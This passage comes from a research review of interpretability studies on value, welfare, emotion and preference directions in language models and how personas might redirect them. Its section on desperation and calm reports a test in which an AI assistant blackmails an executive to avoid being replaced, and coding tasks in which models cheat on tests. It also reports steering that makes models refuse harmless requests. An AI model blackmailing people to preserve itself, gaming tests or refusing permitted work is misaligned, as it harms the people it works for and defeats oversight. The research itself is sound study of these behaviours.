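A second direction from the same games, the boundary axis, comes closer. The researchers found it by comparing the whole paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the next one, written after the first +1. After the word training, the favoured word ranked higher on this axis both in the user's list and in the reply. In the original Qwen, steering a listed word along the axis raised how often the model chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. This effect is much smaller than Gemma's swing from 1% to 99%,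 but it suggests that a model can have separate directions for "this is going well" and "this is good".

Other kinds of training also change readings on the value axis. Jiang and colleagues examined a version of Nemotron, a larger model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI. They built a value axis from the model before this fine-tuning. The original model's readings just before the reply were about the same whether or not the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs. The fine-tuned model's readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher when it did. The model may have come to associate evaluation with reward, or evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

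### The functional welfare axis

Words like "accordion" have meanings, even if they have no obvious moral weight. To see what reward does by itself, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove as much meaning as possible in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained several language models to move through a maze made of emoji. Stepping on a rolodex brought a penalty, stepping on a ruler brought a reward, and stepping on a receipt brought a very small penalty. The researchers call these tiles Mold, Gold and Path, but the models never saw those names or a map of the maze. At each turn, a model read which emoji lay to the north, east, south and west, and answered with one letter.

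After training, the researchers averaged the activations on runs that ended on Gold and subtracted the average on all other runs. They did the same for Mold. The two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if they were two ends of one scale. The effects were the same when the researchers swapped the emoji, so that the rolodex earned the reward and the ruler the penalty. What the vectors capture therefore depends on which outcome earned the reward, not on anything the models already associated with rulers.

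Steering along the scale also affected behaviour far outside the maze. Pushing towards Mold made a model answer questions about its own state more negatively, doubt correct answers, refuse harmless requests and fall into loops of self-correction ("Wait — no, that's not right"). Pushing towards Gold had the opposite effects. Negative emotion concepts fell on the Mold side and positive ones on the Gold side, but the alignment is loose. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a critical review of such studies, gives a cosine of only 0.12 between the scale and the main axis separating pleasant from unpleasant emotion concepts. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but most of the scale is unrelated to that axis.

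Readings on the scale were also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones on maths and general-knowledge questions. This held among answers of similar confidence, so the scale doesn't measure confidence alone. But Williams notes that on the GSM8K maths problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" just before taking the reading. Those readings may reflect only what the model was told, not its own judgement of the answer.

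The most important result for redirection came from adding vectors from a maze-trained model to the same model before maze training. Han and colleagues found that the vectors already affected mood, confidence, backtracking and refusal, even in models with no post-training at all. Models placed maze outcomes along the axis these vectors define only after maze training. The axis therefore existed first, and maze training linked the ruler to one end and the rolodex to the other. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals, and they make no claim about experience.

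#### An objection about the comparison groups

The near-opposite vectors sound like a discovery about the model, but some of the opposition comes from the arithmetic. Write *G*, *M* and *P* for the average activations on runs that end on Gold, Mold and Path. If the researchers had compared only Gold with Mold, the two vectors would have been *G* − *M* and *M* − *G*, which are exact opposites in any model. To avoid this, they included the Path runs in both comparison groups:

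Gold vector = *G* − (*M* + *P*)/2

Mold vector = *M* − (*G* + *P*)/2

This pooling makes the opposition between the Gold and Mold vectors harder to interpret, because the Mold vector still subtracts *G* and the Gold vector still subtracts *M*. Even three groups at equal distances from one another, with no ordering from bad to good, would give a cosine of −0.5 between the two vectors.

Han replied that the Path activations lie between the other two, although the three form more of a triangle than a line. He also pointed to a version of the analysis that subtracts only Path, and the resulting vectors, *G* − *P* and *M* − *P*, are still nearly opposite. This answers the objection, because three equally distant groups would give a cosine of +0.5 between these vectors, so a strongly negative cosine has to come from the model.

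In the same exchange, the reader asked whether a trained model regards itself as seeking Gold. Han thinks it probably doesn't "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though he hasn't tested this rigorously. If he is right, the training attached the scale to outcomes in only one setting. Qwen's word training had a broader effect, because it also raised a word's reading in ordinary sentences, but only when those sentences were in the model's own reply.

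#### Monitoring or motivation?

It is also unclear what a model uses the scale for. Williams points out that Han and colleagues extracted it at the end of a run, so it seems to track outcomes the model has reached or is about to reach. They found no separate scores for the available moves, which a model would need if it chose by comparing them. There is also no evidence that the model learns from the scale. During training, the reward is computed outside the network and used directly to update the weights, so learning doesn't require an internal copy of it.

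Williams leaves open the possibility that the model makes a simpler choice, between carrying on and trying something else, and switches when the reading drops below some threshold. This would explain the backtracking, and it fits what Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen. But Han and colleagues measured backtracking only on maths problems. In the maze, a model can't retrace its steps because every tile turns into Mold once the model leaves it.

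A blog post, *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, makes a related distinction between registering failure and reacting to it. A model needs to register its mistakes, but it doesn't need to react by refusing harmless requests. The axis combines the two, and the post warns that pushing a failing model towards the Gold end could teach it to treat failure as success. A villain persona and an assistant persona might also register failure in the same way but react to it differently.

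### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

A direction can involve every number in an activation. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) call each of these numbers a neuron, and in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* they asked whether a few neurons carry most of the information about reward.

To find value neurons, they trained a small neural network with TD learning to read one layer's activations and estimate the chance that the model would end up with a correct answer. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights, a few at a time. The estimates were about as good with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. When the network read the activations before the model had written anything, its AUROC averaged a modest 0.67 across four models and two tests. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, and the length of the question alone gave 0.62. At the end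 of the answer, the network's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

The model's dopamine neurons predict prediction errors, which are changes in its estimated chance of success (V). Xu and colleagues estimated V at each paragraph of a solution by letting the model finish the problem several times from that point and counting how often it succeeded. They calculated the error as the change in V from one paragraph to the next, and trained a second small network to predict it. In one example, the activity of a single neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found the key step of a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped in another problem when the model made a logical mistake.

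Examples like these are the clearest cases. Across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged only 0.28, even with errors smaller than 0.3 excluded. The predictions are still useful. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of a set of maths problems when they wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error, compared with 66.1% when they kept one at random.

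#### Switching the neurons off

Xu and colleagues tested the value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model had solved 75.2% of the maths problems. The results depended on the layer:

| Layer | Value neurons off | Same number of random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

These neurons clearly matter, though it is harder to tell whether they represent value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success might be overconfident or give up too early, but there is no obvious reason for it to lose nearly all its ability to do maths. In a second test, switching off value neurons in layer 2 hurt reasoning much more than recall of facts, and accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 42.6% to 46.2%. This is what we would expect if the neurons represent value, but it would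 also fit general damage, because a small disturbance at every token can ruin a solution hundreds of tokens long and leave a short factual answer intact.

Another possible explanation is that the method selects neurons with unusually large activations, which networks often can't function without. Xu and colleagues switched off several known kinds of such neurons in layer 2, and this did much less harm. They still list the overlap with large activations as an open problem, along with whether a fresh set of solutions would select the same neurons, and they describe the interventions as preliminary.

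#### Is "dopamine" the right name?

In the standard view, summarised in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), prediction errors update an animal's estimates of value, and dopamine cells are thought to signal those errors. Xu and colleagues show that a signal in the model correlates with the error, but not that anything in the model learns from it. The model's weights are fixed while it writes a solution, so any updating would have to happen within the text it is processing, and nobody has looked for that here.

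The biology is also less settled than the name implies. In The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida says that other mechanisms support reward learning too. Under a rival theory, dopamine signals whether one event caused another. Xu and colleagues say that their comparison is about computational role and doesn't establish a biological correspondence. "Prediction-error neurons" would be a more accurate name, though even that overstates the match, given the average correlation.

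### New targets for an old signal

The maze and reward-neuron studies both found that much of the structure was present before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a Qwen model with two versions of it trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. Roughly 44% of the top 1% of value neurons in the original were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up study of the maze by Abdullah and colleagues, which found that the welfare axis was already a small but reliable part of what a model can put into words, and that reinforcement learning amplified it.

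Reward may not be essential. The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. The word training in Qwen used pairs of answers and no running score. All these methods make some outputs more likely than others, and that seems to be enough to connect a new target to the signal.

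In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a direction from passages describing pleasant and unpleasant states of mind. They had a model write short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and then reread the text while they steered along this direction only in the parts about one zone. After turning the steering off, they had the model choose between the zones. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, although the text was the same.

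Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment on versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, saved at different stages of training. The effect was almost absent in the version that had only learned to predict text, and small after supervised fine-tuning. Most of it appeared during DPO. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, the direction itself hardly changed over the same period. So preference training in this model seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to choice. However, two models lack a robust version of the effect, and one of them is Gemma-3-27B, in which the preference vector strongly steers choices.

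None of these experiments compares personas with opposed preferences. The closest is the swapped-emoji control, in which one model learns to seek the ruler and avoid the rolodex, another learns the opposite, and the same kind of scale appears in both. But those models were trained separately, each with a single goal, whereas the Assistant and a villain share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. A closer test would train one model to seek the ruler under one persona and the rolodex under another, then check whether both personas' successes fall at the same end of the axis.

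## Directions that track emotion and agreement, and whether all these are one signal

Researchers have found directions that run from good to bad using emotion words, opinions, and passages about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, as well as reward. These directions affect what a model chooses. If they are all the same direction, the experiments together support a shared evaluator more strongly than any one of them does. Otherwise, there may be several evaluative signals, and a persona could redirect one without changing the others.

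### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that way. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is then

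*v*ₑ = (average over stories about *e*) − (average over all 171 emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

To check whether a vector made this way only detects emotional words, the researchers used a message in which a user tells Claude that he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In the later layers, the reading for "terrified" went up, although the message was just as cheerful.

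Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors relate to one another. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, position on this component correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find the emotion. So the main axis of the model's emotion vectors is roughly valence, or how positive or negative a state is. A second component corresponded to intensity (*r* = 0.66).

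The researchers don't find this surprising, and they expect a simple text encoder would give a similar result. The geometry shows that the model encodes which emotions are pleasant, information also found in a good thesaurus, but not that the model favours anything.

The geometry replicates well. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the method on two small open-weight models and found correlations with human valence ratings that peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports correlations between 0.711 and 0.777 for six Gemma 2 models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a valence axis in a Gemma model with no post-training, so a network can acquire the axis from learning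 to predict text alone.

However, the axis appears at very different depths in the two models. In Apertus-8B, the first component was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation passed 0.60 about 63% of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked before the midpoint and then fell sharply. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the direction that best matched valence often changed from one layer to another. They did no steering, so their results don't show whether either model uses the axis.

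### From emotion to preference

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect Claude's preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities, offered them to the model in pairs, and recorded whether it leaned towards answering "A" or "B". From these answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

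Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity by itself and measured the emotion vectors on the words naming the activity. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74.

For the steering test, the researchers added one emotion vector to the words of half the activities and left the rest unchanged. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had previously chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, those whose readings had correlated more strongly with preference also shifted preference more when used for steering (*r* = 0.85).

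This resembles the preference vector's effect in Gemma-3-27B, but Claude only named the option it preferred, whereas Gemma had to carry out the task it picked. The steering was also much stronger in Claude, at half the average activation norm across several middle layers, compared with 6% at a single layer in Gemma.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude with its base model, the version before post-training. The two had similar emotion readings and similar preferences over the same activities, except that misaligned and unsafe activities scored lower after post-training. Post-training seems to have changed the scores of some activities without creating a new set of preferences.

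### Whose emotion is it?

A shared evaluator would be hard to defend if the model had one set of emotion vectors for the Assistant and another for everyone else. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and assigned each speaker a random emotion. They could then build four vectors for an emotion such as anger, by measuring the human's anger and the assistant's anger during each speaker's turns.

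The vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns was almost the same as the vector for the human's anger during the human's turns. But the vector for the current speaker's anger was nearly at right angles to the vector for the other party's anger. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, whichever character is in each role.

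The vectors don't follow one character through a conversation either. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the vectors track a story's character while Claude writes the story, and may go back to representing Claude's own reactions when it ends. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to find each speaker's lasting emotional state, including hidden emotions. It did far better than chance on new dialogues of the same kind. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

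These results suggest that personas share the same representations of emotion. When a villain is speaking, the model would use the same "happy" direction as it does for the Assistant, but different things would activate it. However, none of these dialogues was designed to contrast characters with opposed values. They show that the model represents anger with the same vector whichever character is angry, but not that it represents cruelty as pleasant when a cruel character is speaking.

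### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The best-known results of Sofroniew and colleagues concern misbehaviour. In one test scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version identifies the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't attempt blackmail.

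Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activation norm raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

A second test used seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution can pass. The model can report this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. As the researchers moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, at up to 10% of the norm, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Subtracting calm left obvious traces in the model's reasoning, such as outbursts in capital letters. In the researchers' example of added desperation, the reasoning stayed composed while the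 model cheated.

Valence predicts which activities Claude prefers, but Claude's response to a threat depends on which emotion is active, so a low evaluative signal doesn't by itself explain bad behaviour. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering towards "desperate", which is also unpleasant, more than tripled it. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage.

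### Good and true on one axis

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) studied opinions instead of feelings. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the end of the prompt, using 134 statements on which the model's verdicts were about evenly split. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the verdict. When the model gave ratings from 0 to 9 instead, the first component was similar (*r* = 0.761).

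Steering along this component also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It shifted the model's choice between word pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

To test whether the same axis covers facts, the researchers asked 100 questions about alphabetical order, such as whether it is right that "a" comes before "b", and took the main component of those activations as a truth axis. Readings on the opinion and truth axes correlated at 0.995. A similar comparison with an axis derived from pleasant and unpleasant words gave a correlation of 0.964. Lu, Song and Wang call the opinion axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it reflects both what the model rates as good and what it agrees is true.

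These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. In both tasks the activations fall into two groups, right and wrong or pleasant and unpleasant, and any two directions that separate the groups well will give highly correlated readings. Comparing the axes' weights is a stricter test. In this model the weights had a correlation of 0.640 for truth and 0.556 for valence, and across eight models the correlation ranged from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth and from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a correlation close to 0, so the overlap is substantial, but it is only partial. Squaring the correlation gives a rough measure of how much of one axis lies along the other, which for this model is 41% for truth and 31% for valence.

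In most of the models, the axis tracks what the model is about to endorse, so "true" is also slightly the wrong word for it. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the alphabet questions right, and its axis predicted the model's own answers perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but the correct answers much less well (0.706). The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, is an exception, because its axis predicted the correct answers (0.999) better than the model's own (0.938).

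#### Arguments that follow the verdict

Lu, Song and Wang then tested how the axis affects reasoning. They asked the model to write out its thinking before answering, and steered it towards either the right answer or the wrong one. If steering biased only the final answer, the thinking would stay intact and the answer would contradict it. This happened, but more often the thinking changed to fit the answer. For example, when steered to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

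The researchers call this a coherent hallucination, meaning a logical argument from a false premise. Full steering towards the wrong answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 on the alphabet task and about 19 on factual questions. On a question about toads and frogs, the model focused on the animals' differences when steered towards "no" and on their shared classification when steered towards "yes". All eight models produced coherent hallucinations more often under this kind of pressure, and the larger ones were no more resistant.

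On debatable statements, such as that aliens have visited Earth, steering moved the whole argument from scepticism to endorsement. Many of the arguments still met the researchers' criteria for soundness, including 66.7% of those steered at full strength against the statement and 36.7% of those steered at full strength in favour of it. A model can apparently argue well for whichever side it is steered toward by selecting the evidence. This is a useful precedent for redirection because it shows reasoning adapting to an evaluative signal when researchers change only that signal.

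#### Truth and the preference vector

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, even though Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to choices between tasks. They used simple statements that both of their models reliably judge correctly, and presented each either as something the user asks the model to say or as the model's own answer to a question. They measured the gap between the vector's scores for true and false statements with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The gap was about 1.9 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 for Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores follow bell curves, they could be used to tell a random true statement from a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

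This could mean that the preference vector and the Valence-Assent Axis are the same thing. It could also just reflect the Assistant's honesty. The Assistant would rather not say something false, so a signal that tracks only preference should still separate true statements from false ones.

### Valence without any words

Steering during a conversation usually changes what the model writes, and that text becomes part of the model's input. A model that has written a gloomy description of a place may then avoid the place because of that description rather than as a direct effect of the steering. Berg and Kaiser designed their experiment with two meaningless zones to rule out this explanation.

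The design relies on the key-value cache of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. As a transformer processes text, it stores numbers in this cache for every token at every layer, then uses them when processing later tokens. If an experimenter steers the model while it processes one copy of a conversation but not another, the caches differ even though the words are identical.

In the first version, the model visits each zone six times and writes a few sentences on each visit. The researchers steer it during its visits to one zone, switch the steering off, and ask which zone it would like to continue in. They measure the answer as a margin:

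*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)

They calculate *m* once with the original cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the same text without steering. The second value measures the effect of the words alone, and the difference between the two measures the effect of what the original cache retained from steering. In OLMo-2-32B, both effects grew with steering strength.

In the second version, the researchers steer the model only as it rereads its descriptions, so the text contains no evidence of the steering. In one sample conversation with OLMo, this raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53 and multiplied the odds of choosing the steered zone by almost six.

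The five models with a robust effect were OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, the valence direction had a larger effect than directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, or fast versus slow. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect changed sign, so the steering doesn't simply make the model more likely to name a particular zone.

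Most of this effect in OLMo came from preference training, which left the valence direction almost unchanged. Directions built separately at each of the four training stages had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.995.

#### Maya's visits

Berg and Kaiser also tested whether the model's choice depends on whose visits carry the valence. They rewrote the conversations so that a person named Maya visits the zones, steered the model during the passages about her visits, and then asked the model which zone it would choose for itself. Steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, but steering the model's own visits did not consistently have the larger effect in any model.

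When Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation, the effect of steering depended partly on whose visits were steered. Steering Maya's visits affected the model's choice only 79% to 91% as much as steering the model's own visits, and predictions of Maya's choice depended more on her visits. But the model also predicted that Sam, who had visited neither zone, would prefer the positively steered one at least as strongly as the model itself did.

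Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mostly gives the zone a value, and that whoever is making a choice then uses that value. This agrees with the finding that emotion vectors in Claude are not tied to any particular character. It also fits the idea that personas redirect a shared evaluative signal, which requires a common scale that any persona can use.

However, Maya, Sam and the model would all be expected to like pleasant places, so the experiment covers only one kind of taste. A sadist might prefer the zone where Maya had a terrible time, so making a sadist the chooser would show whether the value belongs to the zone or depends on who is choosing. If the sadist's choices also moved towards the positively steered zone, the stored value would affect his choices in the same way as the Assistant's.

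### Bad news early, good news late

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that models process good and bad separately, rather than as opposite ends of one axis, as in the work described so far. The study tested three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 100 sets of messages, each with a positive, a negative and a neutral version. In one set, the writer is accepted into a dream PhD programme, is rejected from it, or just receives an email about it.

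Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news version into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction from words like "noted" and "sorry" towards words like "congratulations". The layer with the greatest effect was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

The difference held in all three models, but Venkatesh acknowledges a simpler explanation than two kinds of valence. Words such as "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough for an early layer to detect without much context, while detecting good news may require combining more context.

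The steering results in the same study also count against a complete separation. Venkatesh found that adding a single direction from the good-news layer made the replies to 92% to 100% of neutral messages more positive, and subtracting it made the replies to 70% to 84% more negative. The direction from the bad-news layer was much less reliable, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the expected effect. All of these results are consistent with an early detector for bad news that feeds into a common scale in later layers.

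OLMo shows another asymmetry between good and bad when it can control its own steering. Berg and Kaiser gave it one tool that cancels steering and another that applies it. It cancelled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. But it rarely used the second tool to steer itself positively. If the signal had two symmetrical ends, the model should apply positive steering about as readily as it cancels negative steering, unless its ordinary state is already close to the positive end.

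### Are these one signal?

The table compares these directions with those that researchers found through task choices and reward.

| Signal | How researchers extracted it | Models | What it predicts | What steering does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Probe fitted to utilities from task choices | Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3.5-122B | Task choices, and whether a statement is true | In Gemma, decides which task the model picks; no comparable effect in Qwen |
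| Value axis | Activations after a rewarded word minus those before it | Qwen3-8B | Whether the model thinks its answer is correct | Changes confidence and backtracking, but not choice from a user's list |
| Functional welfare axis | Maze runs with good endings compared with the others | Several | Right and wrong answers | Changes reported mood, confidence, backtracking and refusal |
| Emotion vectors | Stories about 171 emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated preferences between activities | Shifts those preferences; "desperate" and "calm" change rates of blackmail and cheating |
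| Valence-Assent Axis | Main component of activations during opinion judgments | Qwen2.5-14B and seven others | Support or opposition, agreement with facts | Changes the verdict and the argument for it |
| Hidden-valence direction | Pleasant passages minus unpleasant ones | Seven open-weight models | Mainly a tool for steering | Makes a zone more or less attractive, robustly in five models |

The most direct test of whether these directions are one signal would be the cosine between each pair. Most pairs in the table come from different models, so their cosines would be meaningless because every network arranges its activations in its own way. A few comparisons exist within single models. Lu, Song and Wang found that the Valence-Assent Axis overlaps moderately with axes for valence and truth. The functional welfare axis aligns only loosely with the main axis of pleasant and unpleasant emotion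 concepts.

Gemma-3-27B has both a preference vector, which predicts best at layer 32, and a hidden-valence direction from layer 31. The cosine between them would be useful and easy to compute, but Berg and Kaiser don't report it. They suggest instead that future work apply their method to choices between real tasks.

Without such measurements, the main evidence comes from cases where one signal affects a choice and another doesn't. Steering an option in the user's text along the value axis does not make Qwen3-8B pick it, whereas steering with the preference vector almost determines Gemma's choice. But these are different models, and the preference vector doesn't steer choice well in Qwen-3.5-122B either. A comparison within Qwen3-8B gives better evidence for separate signals. Steering along the boundary axis slightly affected the model's choices on the same lists of words where steering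 along the value axis did not.

Gemma-3-27B is a second case, since it responds strongly to the preference vector but shows no robust hidden-valence effect. This is some evidence for two signals, because both experiments steer the same model only on the text about an option, not at the moment of choice. But they steer at different layers, which may explain the difference. Berg and Kaiser used the middle layer of every model, which in Gemma is layer 31, where even preference steering had only a modest effect. The hidden-valence direction might do much better at layer 23, where preference steering works best.

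Other signs also suggest that Gemma was a poor subject for the zone experiment. It tended to turn against any zone where the researchers steered it, whatever the direction, and strong steering made it worse at recalling what it had written. When Berg and Kaiser combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, the valence direction had more effect in Gemma than any of 24 random directions, although the effect shrank at the highest doses. Gemma's result therefore seems weak and messy rather than absent.

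A more general problem is that good qualities tend to occur together for the Assistant. Its statements are mostly true, the tasks it prefers are mostly harmless and pleasant, and it usually succeeds at them. A direction built from the contrast between any one of these qualities and its opposite will pick up some of the others, even if the model represents each separately. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where they don't all occur together, such as a painful truth, a dull task the model is certain to get right, or a tragic story it likes writing. The blackmail experiment includes one such case, since sadness and desperation have similar valence but opposite effects.

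The evidence fits several overlapping directions better than a single one. If so, a persona could redirect some of them without the others. For example, a villain who enjoys fraud still needs to know whether his code works and whether his victim's bank is open. His persona could move fraud to the favourable end of the preference vector while his confidence and his agreement with facts work as they do in the Assistant.

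## What happens to the preference direction when the persona changes

Gilg and colleagues fitted Gemma-3-27B's preference vector to the choices of the default Assistant. They then had the model choose between tasks as six other characters, and checked whether the Assistant's vector could predict and steer those characters' choices too.

The researchers tried fifteen persona prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the personas with similar preferences, and took one from each group, because the test would have been too easy if the personas had all been alike. Aura, which they measured separately, represents a group that also contains a poet.

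| Persona | What the prompt describes | Ranked near the top | Ranked near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Loves proofs and definite answers | A collision between two steel balls | A scene for a romantic comedy |
| Strategist | Wants influence and despises servile work | A game played with two boxes | A plan for starting a healthy diet |
| Contrarian | Wants the task nobody else would pick | What happens if a one-inch cube spins at 8 billion rpm | Three tips for staying organised |
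| Slacker | Avoids effort | Whether sharks are mammals, true or false | How to hijack accounts after a data breach |
| Aura | An AI that believes it has experiences | "Can stagnation be good?" | A table of five AI companies |
| Damien Kross | Enjoys cruelty for its own sake | Inventing fictional documents and personal messages | Describing the feeling of accomplishment |

The mathematician and the strategist agree most (their utilities correlate at 0.51), and the slacker and Kross disagree most (−0.27).

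### Predicting one character's choices with another's probe

A probe that reproduced the mathematician's ranking would score 0.51 on the strategist, because the two characters have similar preferences. Gilg and colleagues therefore use the correlation between the two characters' utilities as the baseline, and only a score above it is evidence that the probe follows the new character.

Kross is the most informative case because his utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), yet the Assistant's probe predicts them with a correlation of +0.243. Noise can't explain this, because a noisy copy of the Assistant's ranking would have a correlation with Kross's utilities that was closer to zero but still negative. The choice of test tasks is also an unlikely explanation, since with 1,000 tasks the standard error of a correlation this size is about 0.03.

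The correlation of 0.243 is still weak. The Assistant's probe accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, compared with about 75% for the Assistant's own. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the earlier write-up of the project, a probe trained on another villain, Mortivex, did much better. Its correlation with Kross's utilities was 0.68, which accounts for about 46% of the variation. A probe trained on Kross himself should be able to do at least as well. His activations therefore contain a lot of information about his preferences that the Assistant's probe does not capture.

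The same write-up also tested the Assistant's probe on Kross, where it scored −0.16. A probe that still tracked only the Assistant's preferences would score almost exactly that if Kross's baseline was about the same. The earlier probe came from a neighbouring layer and token and was trained on a larger set of tasks, but the later checks suggest that none of these differences should matter much. The two rounds of the project therefore support opposite conclusions about Kross. In the earlier round, the probe did better on milder characters, scoring 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 for an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive, and 0.38 for Mortivex.

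The correlation could also turn slightly positive without harmful tasks becoming favourable. The Assistant's ranking combines a dislike of harmful requests with other preferences, such as a liking for fiction. If the Kross prompt only weakened the probe's response to harm, the remaining preferences might overlap with Kross's enough to produce a small positive correlation.

The pattern holds across personas, not only for Kross. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and applied it to the other six. The probes beat the baseline in all 42 combinations. The average correlation was about 0.44 and stayed near that level from layer 25 to layer 53.

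Transfer often worked better in one direction than the other. The median difference was 0.19, and the largest was 0.45, between Kross and the mathematician. The contrarian's probe transferred best at every layer, although it was the worst at predicting its own persona's preferences. The slacker's probe was the best on its own persona and the worst on others. Perhaps it mainly detects how long a task would take, which is easy to read from the activations but matters little to the other personas' preferences.

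### Harmful and harmless requests change places

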